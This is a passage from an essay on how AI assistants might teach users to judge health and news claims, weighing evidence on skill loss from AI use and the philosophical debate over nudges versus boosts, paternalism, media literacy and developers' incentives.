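The evidence on the effects of years of use comes from studies that didn't assign anyone to use AI. Trattner summarises one by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but other things, such as the mix of patients, could also have changed.

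David Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. In a working paper, they estimate that students who started using AI got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams. This fits the Turkish trial well, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how these students would have done without it. By contrast, Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Sheer Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions and, once it was removed, had left them neither better nor worse at the task.

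Most of these trials also used models that are several generations old. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the news readers and developers used GPT-4o. Newer models can probably give better hints and make fewer mistakes, but they can also do more of the user's work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that complete whole tasks without waiting for questions, since some of their participants seemed to learn by working out what to ask. A more capable model may not change much by itself, though. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on students' results.

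Nobody appears to have run the trial that would matter most for assistants, in which ordinary adults use one for their own questions for six months or a year and then judge new claims without it. Researchers could randomly assign participants to receive plain answers, answers with a lesson attached, or no AI. It would be hard to keep the last group from using AI. In an early pilot of the programming study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did after a strict warning.

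### When the assistant is always there

That difficulty raises a doubt about the test, because people's performance without an assistant may not matter much if they nearly always have one. As Trattner says, a calculator can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic. A user who can check any medical claim on her phone in ten seconds could reasonably ask why she should learn to check them without it.

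Trattner thinks retained skill matters most when people use a tool repeatedly for something they could learn, are likely to face similar situations without it, and would suffer serious consequences from mistakes. Judging health claims often meets these conditions. A patient may have to respond to a doctor's figures during a short appointment. Even when she can ask an assistant on her phone, she won't ask about a claim unless it strikes her as doubtful, and people never check most of what they read or hear.

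Skill in using an assistant should also count as a competence. Lateral reading depends on a search engine, and we still consider fact-checkers skilled even though they would do badly without one. Similarly, the metacognitive routines that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose as boosts are useful only to someone who has an AI to use.

But good results with an assistant don't prove that the user has this skill. Suppose an assistant answers true-or-false questions and is right 90% of the time. One user copies every answer, so she is also right 90% of the time. Another catches half of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, which makes her right 93% of the time. A test on topics this easy would hardly distinguish the two users. On a topic where the assistant is right only 60% of the time, the first user's accuracy falls to 60% and the second's to 79%.

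Researchers could test whether a feature meant to teach users has worked by removing it while they continue to use an AI assistant. If an assistant has spent a month showing a user the source of each claim, researchers could switch that display off, or give her a different company's assistant, and plant errors in some of the answers. If she then opens the sources unprompted and catches more errors than people who never had the display, she has gained a skill she can use without it. If she accepts whatever the assistant tells her, the display was a nudge that worked only while it was on.

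Unaided skill still matters in this version of the test. To catch a planted error about the supplement, the user has to wonder who ran the trial or ask "half of what?" while reading a fluent, reassuring answer.

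## Is a boost morally better than a nudge as such?

Trial results so far give designers no strong reason to prefer boosts. The effects of several lessons wore off within weeks or months, and people often gained no lasting skill from an AI's help. But defenders of boosts also make a moral case that doesn't depend on boosts working better. They argue that an assistant that offers to teach the supplement user treats her with more respect than one that reorders its reply to influence her, even if she declines the lesson and goes on believing the article.

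If boosts are morally better than nudges as such, developers who had established that a feature was a boost could stop worrying about whether it manipulated anyone. Critics reply that classifying a feature as a boost can't settle whether it is manipulative.

### The case for boosts

In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) divide the usual complaint about nudges into two steps. Critics first identify a property of nudges, such as their ability to work without the person's active contribution. They then argue that this property violates autonomy or dignity. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig reply that boosts mostly lack the property, so the complaint fails at the first step when applied to boosts.

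Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) explain why boosts should respect autonomy more:

1. A boost works only if the person actively cooperates.
2. People can't knowingly cooperate with something hidden, so a boost has to be visible and open about its purpose.
3. Cooperation involves judgement, because the person decides whether to engage with the boost at all.
4. On the dominant accounts of autonomy, an intervention that relies on someone's own judgement respects her autonomy more than one that bypasses it.

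They add that someone who takes up a boost probably wants what it offers, whereas someone who follows a nudge may not.

A booster also leaves more of the decision to the person. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig point out that nudgers choose how people reach a goal, so they need to know the goal. An assistant that teaches the supplement user to look for the missing baseline doesn't need to know what she will do with it. She may decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding a stroke is worth the price.

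Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, argues that nudgers have more to prove than boosters. Nudgers must show that people are making a mistake, that the nudge leaves them better off, and that the way it works doesn't spoil the benefit. Boosters don't have to show any of this, he argues, because a boost works only if the person understands, approves and participates.

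A user's approval of a boost shows that she wants to learn, but the assistant still has to teach her something that works. A user who approves of a lesson in statistics, for example, usually can't tell whether the method is sound, which is why she needs the lesson.

The argument about faulty interventions is more persuasive. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig say that people may notice a defective boost and ask for a better one, but can't complain about a nudge they don't know about. The same applies to interventions by people with bad intentions, so nudging relies more on the designer's goodwill. Suppose an assistant teaches a user that "halves the risk" always means a tiny benefit. She may later read about a disease that kills 200 people in 1,000 and realise that the rule is wrong. If the assistant instead lists a mistaken consensus first, she may never notice that the order influenced her.

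Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig also answer the defence that some nudging is inevitable. They argue that nobody has to nudge where a boost is available. This argument works less well for an assistant, which can add a boost to its reply but still has to present its points in some order.

### Does the distinction make a moral difference?

Sims and Müller (2018), in another paper called *Nudge Versus Boost*, argue that nudges and boosts can't be distinguished, without circularity, in a way that makes the moral difference defenders need. They can accept that the two differ in other ways, but they reject the inference from "this is a boost" to "this is permissible".

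The original argument for boosts is ambiguous, because Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig conclude that the objection from autonomy "does not apply (or applies less)" to boosts. If the stronger claim is true, classifying a feature as a boost is enough to show that the objection doesn't apply to it, but a single boost that works like a nudge would refute that claim. The weaker claim may be true of boosts in general and false of the particular feature a developer wants to release, so she would still have to examine the feature itself, as she would if it were a nudge.

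Sims and Müller consider two ways to distinguish nudges from boosts. The first is to start from paradigm examples, but this has a difficulty that two examples can illustrate. The first example is an invented nudge, a message that tells people how much money they will lose if they don't save energy, instead of how much they will gain if they do. The amounts are the same, but people mind losses more, so the message should persuade more of them. The second is a boost, the natural frequency format, as when an assistant tells a patient that about 9 of every 98 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

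Both examples change only how the facts are presented, and both rely on what the designer knows about how people process information. The designer doesn't ask the reader's permission in either case. Participants in the early frequency experiments had to work out an answer, but they didn't choose the format and may not have known why it helped. The claim that boosts need the person's active cooperation is therefore doubtful for frequency formats, one of the best-known boosts.

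Defenders could respond by counting only long-term boosts, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do when they list their seven differences. But defenders then need a reason for excluding the frequency format. If they exclude it because it works without much cooperation, then cooperation is what matters morally, and it should also count in favour of a nudge that has it. If they exclude it because it doesn't respect autonomy enough, the argument is circular, because they have used a moral verdict to decide what counts as a boost and can't then use the label to support that verdict.

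Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff come close to making autonomy part of the definition when they describe boosts as interventions that preserve people's agency and autonomy. If it is part of the definition, no boost can violate autonomy. But then a developer can't know whether a feature is a boost until she has worked out whether it violates autonomy, which is what she wanted to learn from the label.

The second way to distinguish nudges from boosts is by causal mechanism. Nudges are supposed to exploit a weakness and leave it unchanged, while boosts build on a competence. The frequency format fits this distinction poorly, because it changes what the reader sees but not her abilities. The terms "weakness" and "competence" also contain a judgement. Both the energy message and the frequency format suit a tendency that people already have, and calling one tendency a weakness implies that it leads people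 to make mistakes.

This second point is less damaging for beliefs than for choices. Probability problems have right answers, so researchers can test, without first making a moral judgement, whether a format brings people closer to them. They can also test whether people respond to the evidence. If breast cancer were more common, a positive test would be more worrying, and a reader could see this from the counts. A loss frame, by contrast, pushes people towards saving energy whether or not the measures are worth the effort.

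Helping someone use the evidence therefore differs from pushing them toward one side, and the difference plausibly matters morally. But it doesn't separate boosts from nudges, because accuracy prompts and plain warnings, which most people call nudges, can also help people use evidence.

### Is it a boost to let someone else nudge you?

Luc Bovens reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He was responding to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (2025), in which Hertwig, Michie and colleagues argue that people can't be autonomous unless society nurtures their agency. They also warn that interventions that leave people uninformed may undermine trust.

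Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, accepts that self-nudging is a boost, since people who use an app like one sec become better at correcting themselves. He then considers another of Hertwig and his colleagues' recommendations, making family meals 50% longer so that children eat more fruit and vegetables. The children gain no competence from this, while the parent who plans the meals learns how to nudge them. Serving food on smaller plates, a classic nudge, would be just as much a boost for the parent.

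Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff had conceded something similar in a note. When researchers coach parents to do playful maths with their children at bedtime, they boost the parents' ability to steer the children. Whether something is a boost can therefore depend on whose point of view one takes. If an assistant teaches the supplement user to word a post so that her friends believe it, the assistant boosts her competence and helps her nudge them.

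Bovens's main argument is that if someone can increase her capacities by nudging herself, she can equally do so by letting somebody else nudge her. She might ask her spouse to plan healthier meals, or choose an employer whose meal plan encourages healthy eating. Bovens extends this to politics, where citizens could boost their joint capacities through the nudges of a government they have elected. To protect people who object, he would require these nudges to be transparent and easy to resist.

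The argument is weakest where it moves from a spouse to a government. A woman who asks her spouse for smaller portions has agreed to them, but someone who voted against the government hasn't agreed to its nudges. Bovens's safeguards make the government's nudges easier for that voter to escape, which is different from choosing them. An AI company has even less of a claim to permission, because its users don't elect it and many never read its terms.

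The step from nudging oneself to asking a particular person for help is much more convincing. A defender of boosts could point out that a self-nudger understands the method and can use it elsewhere, while someone who leaves everything to her spouse learns nothing. This is a good reason not to call the spouse's help a boost. But she asked for the smaller portions, and her consent justifies them even if she learns nothing, so they aren't disrespectful.

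Bovens concludes that academics invented labels such as "nudge" and "boost" for marketing, and that these labels are little help in moral analysis. He compares them to "glamping", a word that attracted more people to comfortable camping. He says one has to look at a policy's details and the setting it operates in to judge it.

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, admit that labels can oversimplify. But they think a label can stand for a coherent set of ideas, which helps policymakers see what an intervention targets, how far it assumes people can improve, and which values it reflects. They add that labels can affect the people they describe, and argue that treating the public as deficient during the COVID-19 pandemic damaged trust and made people less willing to follow the rules. They also say boosting is one of several policy tools, so their case for it isn't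 a case against seat belt laws or tobacco taxes.

These are good reasons to keep the labels, but they don't show that a label is enough to decide whether a particular intervention is acceptable. The label "boost" may help a developer find ideas and choose a goal, but she will still need to check what she has built. Hertwig and colleagues also say that boosts fit better with respect for human agency, but they don't directly answer the argument about giving others permission to nudge.

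### What matters whatever the label

Much of the case for boosts does not depend on the label "boost". Other things being equal, an assistant respects a user more if she can see what it is doing, if it needs her cooperation, and if it pursues a goal she has chosen. Lessons usually do well on all three, so the label is a reasonable first guess at whether an intervention respects the user, but the table shows why it is only a first guess.

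| What the assistant does | Usual label | Does it need her cooperation? | Can she see how it works? | Whose goal does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the consensus first to make her doubt the claim | Triggering nudge | No | Rarely | The designer's |
| Does the same, with a note explaining why | Triggering nudge | No | Yes, if she reads the note | The designer's |
| Adds counts beside a percentage | Short-term boost or educative nudge | Very little | Partly | Hers, if she wants to know how large the effect is |
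| Teaches her lateral reading when she asks | Long-term boost | Yes | Yes | Hers |
| Follows an instruction she wrote to put counterarguments first | Self-nudge, and so a boost | Only when she writes it | Yes, while she remembers it | Hers |

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that people may notice a default without understanding how it affects their behaviour. Similarly, a user shown the frequency format can see the counts without realising that they make the benefit look smaller than "halves the risk" does. An assistant could tell her this in a sentence.

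Cooperation has limits too, because people can cooperate only with what they know about. Suppose the user agrees to a lesson on judging health claims, and the assistant asks leading questions that all point to the same verdict on the supplement. She has agreed to learn a method, but not to be steered to a conclusion. A fair lesson would use questions that could have led her to trust the claim if the evidence had been good.

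Cooperation also has to be voluntary. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge that putting boosts in a compulsory school curriculum would curtail students' autonomy. An assistant that refused to say whether the supplement works until the user had finished a lesson would get her cooperation only by withholding the answer she came for. A nudge she could ignore would treat her better in this respect.

### Two replies that are hard to classify

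Suppose the assistant answers the question about the supplement in one sentence, without a verdict or a lesson: "In the trial, strokes fell from 2 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000." The sentence predictably makes the benefit seem smaller than the article did, so it could be a nudge. It also helps the user judge the size of the benefit, so it could be a short-term boost. To decide whether the reply is acceptable, a developer would do better to check whether the assistant presents benefits and harms in the same way than to classify the reply as a nudge or a boost.

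If the supplement also raised the risk of stomach bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the assistant could truthfully say that it "prevents one stroke per 1,000 people but doubles the risk of stomach bleeding". The two changes are the same size, but the harm sounds much larger. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig call this mismatched framing, though in their example the benefits look bigger than the harms. They cite a study of articles published in three major medical journals from 2004 to 2006. A third of the articles that reported both benefits and harms used a different measure for each. A reply that gives counts for the strokes and a relative risk for the bleeding steers the user, even though the counts on their own would be a boost. If the assistant uses counts for both, and does the same for medicines that doctors recommend, the user has little reason to complain, whether the reply is called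 a nudge or a boost.

In another case, the user writes a custom instruction in March asking the assistant to steer her: "I fall for health fads, so always give me the case against a treatment first." When she asks about the supplement in April, the assistant gives the objections first and the company's claim last. This order seems to be a nudge under the reversibility test, but Bovens would say that she has increased her own capacities. Either way, the reply respects her autonomy because she chose both the goal and the method.

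In October she asks about a blood pressure tablet that her doctor has prescribed, and the assistant again starts with the objections. Taken literally, her instruction covers the tablet, but she wrote it to protect herself from fads. If she has forgotten the instruction, she may think the objections come first because the tablet is a poor choice. Her permission in March is a weak justification for this reply. The assistant could tell her that it put the objections first because of her instruction, and ask whether she wants the same for prescribed medicines.

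## Is it paternalistic to choose which skills users acquire?

Few users ask to learn a specific skill. The woman with the supplement article wants to know whether to believe it, and the assistant's designers have already decided which skill, if any, it will offer to teach her. She can decline the offer, but she isn't shown the skills they left out.

Whoever designs a boost makes four decisions that its recipients usually don't:

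- which competence to build
- what counts as using it well
- which sources and standards to treat as sound
- whether to teach someone who asked only for an answer

Choosing which lesson to offer a user hardly interferes with the question she is asking now, but it may affect how she looks into many later ones, and nobody has asked her whether she wants that.

### Which competence to build

A woman invited to breast screening could learn how likely screening is to save her life, how likely it is to lead to treatment she doesn't need, or what a positive result means. Bovens uses breast screening to question whether a health service should always aim for the fullest understanding.

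He discusses a graphic by Mike Pearson that compares 200 women who go for screening with 200 who don't. The statistician David Spiegelhalter has used it to explain the benefits and harms of screening.

| Outcome | 200 women without screening | 200 women with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 4 | 3 |
| Have treatment and survive | 8 | 12 |
| Have a harmless cancer that nobody finds | 3 | 0 |

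Screening therefore saves one woman in 200 and leads three to have treatment they didn't need. Of the 12 screened women who survive treatment, 8 would have survived without screening and 3 had a cancer that would never have threatened them. All 12 may believe that screening saved their lives, but it saved only one of them.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic. Bovens suspects it feared that women would stay away from screening. The NHS leaflet does give the main figures in words: for every 200 women screened, one life is saved and three women are treated needlessly, which adds up to about 1,300 lives and 4,000 needless treatments a year. Bovens thinks a health service must tell the truth, but that when improving people's understanding would harm public health, it may want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

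If the graphic persuaded 5% of the women who now attend to stay away, and their risks were average, about 65 more women would die of breast cancer each year and about 200 fewer would have needless treatment. Hertwig and colleagues say the women themselves should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because their preferences differ, and that they need full information to do so. The researchers don't trust a medical industry with vested interests, or well-meaning choice architects, to decide for everyone.

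They also reply that the graphic leaves out false positives, the women who get a worrying result but turn out not to have cancer. In the problem Gigerenzer gave the gynaecologists, about 18 in every 200 women had a false alarm from a single test. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't remove Bovens's difficulty, because women who learn about false alarms as well as needless treatment may be even less likely to attend screening.

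The criticism also makes "full understanding" seem a doubtful goal. A designer who adds false positives could also add the side effects of treatment, the pain of a biopsy and the uncertainty in every number. At some point the graphic becomes unreadable, so even a designer who wants women to understand everything has to choose what to include.

A health service should still teach the fuller version, at least for screening. The woman herself bears most of the benefits and harms, and a service that omits a figure *because* she might act on it is filtering. Vaccination against a contagious disease is a harder case, since one person's refusal puts others at risk. Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can give the two main figures, name the others it could explain, and let her choose.

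Bovens has a broader worry about teaching individuals at all. He cites Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argued in 2023 that measures aimed at individuals crowd out changes to the system, because politicians and businesses like to push responsibility onto individuals. An app that helps families practise maths may be valuable, but unequal school funding may matter more. Similarly, an assistant could teach a million readers to ask "half of what?", but they wouldn't need to ask if a regulator made the supplement company print the baseline. Hertwig and colleagues answer that people have to fight for new laws, and that encouraging such collective action is one of their aims. The worry applies more to governments than to developers, who can't pass laws.

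### What counts as reasoning well

Designers also need a standard for marking the user's attempts, and psychologists disagree about what it should be. Research on biases usually compares people's answers with the rules of logic and probability. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination. About 85% said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

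Gigerenzer and others prefer a standard called ecological rationality, which judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the setting where people use it. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported in 2002 that all the German students they asked correctly said that San Diego was larger than San Antonio, compared with 62% of American students. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and guessed that it was bigger. Knowing less helped them, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that always favours using more information.

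The two standards would lead to different lessons about the supplement. A lesson in probability might assume that 5 in 100 such supplements work, and that a trial finds a benefit for 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 supplements, 4 that work and about 5 that don't would have a favourable trial, so the chance that this one works is about 46%. A lesson in shortcuts might teach the user a single rule, such as "Ignore a seller's health claim unless a medical body repeats it."

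A user who follows the shortcut dismisses the supplement in seconds. She has made a mistake by the first standard, because she ignored evidence that should have raised her estimate from 5% to 46%, but she may have done well by the second if the rule usually keeps her from wasting money. The rule works where medical bodies keep up with the research and fails for a good treatment that they haven't reviewed yet.

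Designers can test which lesson leaves users with more accurate beliefs about real claims, so they don't have to settle this dispute by taste. The test should use the kind of claims people meet in everyday life. Hertwig and colleagues say that people do particularly badly on written puzzles that give them no chance to learn from experience, so a useful shortcut could score poorly on a quiz made of such puzzles. But designers can't use an accuracy test to decide how much time a correct answer is worth, or whether missing a good treatment is worse than buying a useless one.

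Even a reasonable marking scheme contains judgements that learners might dispute. *Reading Less and Learning More*, which reports the study comparing fact-checkers with historians and students, describes how the researchers scored people's conclusions about the two paediatric organisations. A specific and correct description earned two points, and a vague or indecisive one earned one. A wrong description earned zero, as did the conclusion that the organisations were equally trustworthy.

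The researchers had good grounds for this, since the smaller body was a splinter group with a political aim. But someone who thought a dissenting minority deserved as much trust as a large professional body would also have scored zero, even if she had looked into both carefully.

### Does lateral reading teach trust in institutions?

Lateral reading eventually requires the reader to trust some source. One fact-checker in the same study spent eight seconds on the splinter group's page before looking the group up on Wikipedia, whose entry linked to a newspaper report and two civil rights organisations. He reached the right verdict in under two minutes, but only because he was willing to believe these sources. A reader who distrusts all of them could make the same clicks and learn nothing.

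The technology scholar danah boyd thinks that educators take this trust for granted. She wrote in *Has media literacy become self-destructive?* (2017) that media literacy assumes everyone agrees that major newspapers, scientific journals and experts with advanced degrees are trustworthy. In a talk, *You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?* (2018), she warned that media literacy could become "an assertion of authority over epistemology", a way for one group to dictate how everyone else may know things. She says that many Native American communities give experience more weight than Western science in matters such as weather and medicine, and that religious communities draw on faith.

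She also makes almost the opposite complaint, that critical thinking lessons teach people to distrust everything. Someone who already thinks the news media are dishonest will easily find flaws in them, and may take a lesson on who pays for the news as proof of a conspiracy. The Russian broadcaster RT used "question more" as its slogan and ran an advertisement that invited viewers to question the evidence on climate change.

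Both complaints may be fair, about different lessons or students, but it is hard to fix both at once. A teacher who worries about indiscriminate doubt has to show students whom to believe, which is what the first complaint is about. Caulfield (2018), in *Media Literacy Is About Where To Spend Your Trust*, published shortly before boyd's talk, gives an example close to the supplement case. He asked a class what was wrong with taking advice from Natural News, a health site known for junk science. A student correctly said that the site sells supplements and so has a reason to disparage conventional medicine. The student then said that the Mayo Clinic, a respected American hospital group, was the same because it makes money from patients.

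Caulfield calls this trust compression. Students rate very different sources as all somewhat compromised, and then feel free to believe whichever they like. Another class was unimpressed by an expert whose main article had 34 academic citations, although nobody in the room knew anything about his subject. Caulfield concludes that people have to trust some sources, and that teachers should help them see large differences between sources. If an assistant teaches the supplement user only to ask who profits, she may dismiss her doctor along with the seller.

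Noula (2018), an education researcher at the London School of Economics, argued that boyd was mistaken. Levine, in *media literacy and the social discovery of reality*, summarises another reply, by Renee Hobbs, a leading figure in media education. Hobbs says that the field already welcomes complexity and a range of views, and asks why boyd criticises teachers instead of the large companies that profit from degrading public debate. Hobbs's reply answers the claim that media literacy is crude, but even a sophisticated course must treat some sources as better than others.

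Wineburg, who led much of the research on lateral reading, has responded to a similar challenge. In *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?*, Hess asked him about authorities who had denounced claims that later turned out to be true. Wineburg agreed that authorities had rushed to reject the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. But he said that going from "authorities sometimes err" to trusting none of them leads to "a crippling nihilism". When in doubt, he would choose the Mayo Clinic over a sketchy supplement site.

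This is good advice when the choice is between an established institution and a supplement seller, but it helps less when established institutions disagree. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. The new statement is false, as Rubio (2026) explains in *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo*. Decades of research have found no link, including a 2019 study of all children born in Denmark to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010. The American Academy of Pediatrics called on the CDC to stop spreading falsehoods.

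*El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (Expansión, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization restated in December that there is no link. In *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, Funk (2026) reported in July that the CDC had since revised its page again, but that the new version still says the claim is not evidence-based.

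If an assistant had taught users in 2024 to check vaccine claims with the CDC, that rule would later have led them to a false statement. A user who had learned to compare several sources would have done better, because she would have found American paediatricians, an international body and researchers in Denmark agreeing with one another and contradicting the agency. She would still be relying on institutions, but on several that don't answer to the same health secretary.

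Designers should teach users to judge whether a source deserves trust, for example by checking whether it shows its evidence, corrects its mistakes and agrees with independent sources. A fixed list of good sources is easier to teach, but someone has to notice when a listed source becomes unreliable, and users who have already learned the list won't hear about the change.

These standards still favour scientific evidence over personal experience, so part of boyd's objection applies to them. There is good reason to favour scientific evidence about the supplement, though, because nobody could tell from experience whether a pill lowers the risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Almost everyone avoids a stroke either way. Experience is a much better guide to other questions, such as how to live with the after-effects of a stroke, and teaching users to discount it there would be harder to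 defend.

boyd would rather teach students about their own minds. Her "cognitive strengthening exercises" would show them how they fill gaps in what they read, and how people with different worldviews interpret the same text. She admits that this is an educated guess. Such exercises might make the supplement user more careful and more tolerant, but they wouldn't help her find out who runs the website.

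### Teaching someone who only asked for an answer

Suppose the user asks whether the supplement prevents strokes, and the assistant replies, "What would you want to know about the trial first?" It will give its verdict after she attempts an answer. A student who turns on a study mode has asked to be taught this way, but the supplement user hasn't. The assistant is withholding information she requested, without consulting her, to improve her thinking. This is epistemic paternalism even on Goldman's narrow definition, although the question she gets in the meantime is a boost.

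Someone with one question about a supplement may not want to get better at judging trials, and she may have good reasons to spend her effort elsewhere. A defender of the tutor could cite the Turkish students who did worse in mathematics after practising with an AI that gave them answers, but those students were in class to learn mathematics.

A user does not become less autonomous every time she accepts an answer. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that thinking for oneself comes in degrees and includes trusting others with good reason. They compare two people called Agnes who use Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. One is nine years old and has minimal autonomy when she uses it, while the other is a professional editor and remains highly autonomous. Whether a tool helps or harms a user can therefore depend on what she can already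 do.

On this account, a tutor is more justified in withholding the answer from the child than from the editor. But a general-purpose assistant often can't tell which of them it is talking to. If it withholds answers from everyone, it obstructs people who would gain nothing from working them out, and if it guesses who would benefit, it will insult some of them.

Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people believe they are competent while becoming dependent on a system. A user in this state won't ask for lessons, because she doesn't think she needs them, so waiting for requests isn't enough. The assistant can answer her question and then offer to show how it checked the claim. The offer takes her a few seconds to read, which is hardly a significant interference by Jackson's standard. If she declines, the assistant should drop the subject for a while,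 since repeating the offer under every reply would become nagging.

Some questions are too urgent for the assistant to teach first. If a user asks whether a drooping face is a sign of a stroke, the assistant should tell her that it is and that she should call an ambulance.

### Can designers defend their selection?

The simplest defence of boosts is that people can decline them. This works well when a lesson follows an answer, but not when a tutor withholds the answer. It also doesn't justify the choice of which lessons to offer. Suppose an assistant suggests the same five skills to all of its 100 million users, and none of the five is how to judge whether a medical body has a conflict of interest. Users can decline all five, but they can't choose a skill they have never heard of. Designers could reduce this problem by publishing a longer list and letting users ask for anything else. A language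 model can teach far more subjects than a leaflet can, so a short list is the designers' choice rather than a technical limit.

Another defence is that users can apply general skills to the assistant and its developer. Someone who has learned to ask "half of what?" can ask it when the developer advertises a new model that makes "half as many mistakes". She can also use lateral reading to find out what the developer's critics say. A designer who wanted to control what she believes would be unwise to teach her either skill.

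Narrow skills don't offer this protection. Abstinence education, an example that Sims and Müller also use, can teach teenagers to recognise and resist pressure to have sex. These are real competences, and they work only if the teenagers cooperate. But if the programme teaches nothing about contraception, its designers have decided how teenagers ought to live, and a teenager who chooses to have sex gets little from it. An assistant would do the equivalent if it taught users to resist supplement advertisements but never explained how to recognise a supplement that works.

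Even general skills cause a problem when very many people learn the same few. Suppose there are ten ways of checking a claim, and each fails on a different tenth of all claims. If users are spread evenly among the ten, about 10% of them misjudge each claim, and the other 90% can correct them. If everyone learns the same method, everyone misjudges the same tenth of claims, and nobody notices. The average user is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. But if everyone used one method, companies that want to mislead people would soon learn which claims get through and make more of them. Designers could guard against this by teaching different methods to different users, provided trials showed that the methods were about equally good.

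The third defence compares teaching users skills to schooling. Every curriculum leaves out most of what pupils could learn, and few people think that teaching fractions before statistics wrongs a child. Hertwig and colleagues find it strange to have to defend something as obvious as the value of education. The philosopher Harvey Siegel gives a more exact defence in *Educating Reason* (1988). Children have to accept some beliefs before they can weigh the reasons for them. He argues that this isn't indoctrination if their teachers also encourage them to ask for reasons later, and to give up beliefs that turn out to have none. In his view, teachers indoctrinate when they leave pupils unable or unwilling to question what they have learned.

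Siegel also argues that nobody can coherently ask for a justification of reasoning while refusing to be moved by reasons, because asking for a justification is asking for a reason. This is a fairly strong reply to the charge that critical thinking is only one group's way of knowing. But it only supports responding to reasons in general, not preferring calculation to shortcuts or trusting any particular health agency, so designers still have to defend those choices separately.

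Siegel's test is useful for assistants too. A lesson passes if the assistant explains why a method works and when it doesn't, and welcomes questions about it. A lesson would fail if the assistant told users to trust certain websites and treated doubts about them as a mistake, even if all the websites were excellent.

The comparison with schools has limits. Schools choose for children partly because children can't yet choose well for themselves, while most of an assistant's users are adults. The public can also influence what schools teach. Wineburg told Hess that Illinois, California and New Jersey had passed laws requiring schools to teach students to judge information, and that about 15 other states were considering the subject. Parents and voters who dislike such a law can campaign against it. A company can change its assistant's teaching overnight, in every country at once, without telling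 anyone. The fact that all education selects skills is a good reason to accept selection by assistants, but it does little to justify letting a few people make that selection in private.

### How boosts fare against the five objections

The objection that teaching users skills interferes with their inquiry is weak when they get their answer first and can ignore the lesson. It succeeds against a tutor that withholds answers from people who haven't agreed to this.

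Boosts mostly don't bypass reason, because the user has to understand a method to use it. The exception is a lesson that gets her to trust certain sources without telling her why.

With boosts, the danger is that the paternalist is wrong about which method to teach. Designers can teach a sound method without knowing whether the supplement works, but if they teach everyone the same faulty method, few people will be able to notice the error. This objection remains serious for an assistant with millions of users.

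Offering to teach someone needn't imply that she is incompetent. In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg says that intelligent people often get into trouble online because they think they can judge an unfamiliar page just by looking at it. Nobody has enough expertise to do that in medicine, economics and history alike, so professors need the lesson as much as anyone. Hertwig and colleagues add that psychologists have long paid more attention to studies in which people reason badly than to equally common studies in which they reason well. An assistant does insult users when it teaches only those it considers incompetent, or keeps explaining percentages to a statistician.

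The hardest objection to answer is that boosts impose a view of what is worth knowing. A woman who has learned to read screening statistics, but not to ask what she wants from the rest of her life, may decide whether to have a mammogram by comparing numbers of deaths, because that is what she knows how to do. Designers can't avoid having some view of which skills matter, but they can tell users what it is, offer lessons that don't fit it, and let users and outside critics argue for changes.

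## Do AI developers have reason to withhold boosts?

Designers choose which skills, if any, an assistant teaches, and a company might sometimes prefer that it teach none. A user who has learned to ask "half of what?" is harder to mislead about supplements, but also harder to steer towards what the company wants her to believe or buy.

In a third paper, *Nudge Versus Boost*, Hertwig and Ryall (2020) use game theory to show why someone who could remove a bias might leave it in place. They wrote about governments, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies that make AI assistants.

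### A policymaker who could remove a bias

The game has two players, a policymaker and a person with a bias, who play it over many rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. A decision comes up with two possible actions. One suits the person, and the policymaker may prefer the same action or the other one. Both players see the context, such as a test result, which gives a clue about which action is right.
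2. The policymaker does nothing, nudges or boosts. A nudge changes how the context looks to the person in that round. A boost costs nothing, removes the bias for good and makes all later nudges useless.
3. The person takes the action that seems best to her.
4. Each player gains a point if the action suits them and loses a point if it doesn't.

The person's action is *a*, the action that suits her is *x*, and the action the policymaker wants is *y*. Each is either 1 or −1. The person scores *a* × *x*, and the policymaker scores *a* × *y*.

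If the players want the same thing, a nudge can work as well as a boost. In one of Hertwig and Ryall's examples, a diner wrongly thinks he is good at picking the cafeteria that suits his calorie needs. Without help, he eats the right kind of meal 60% of the time. A nudge towards light meals raises this to 80%, and so does a boost.

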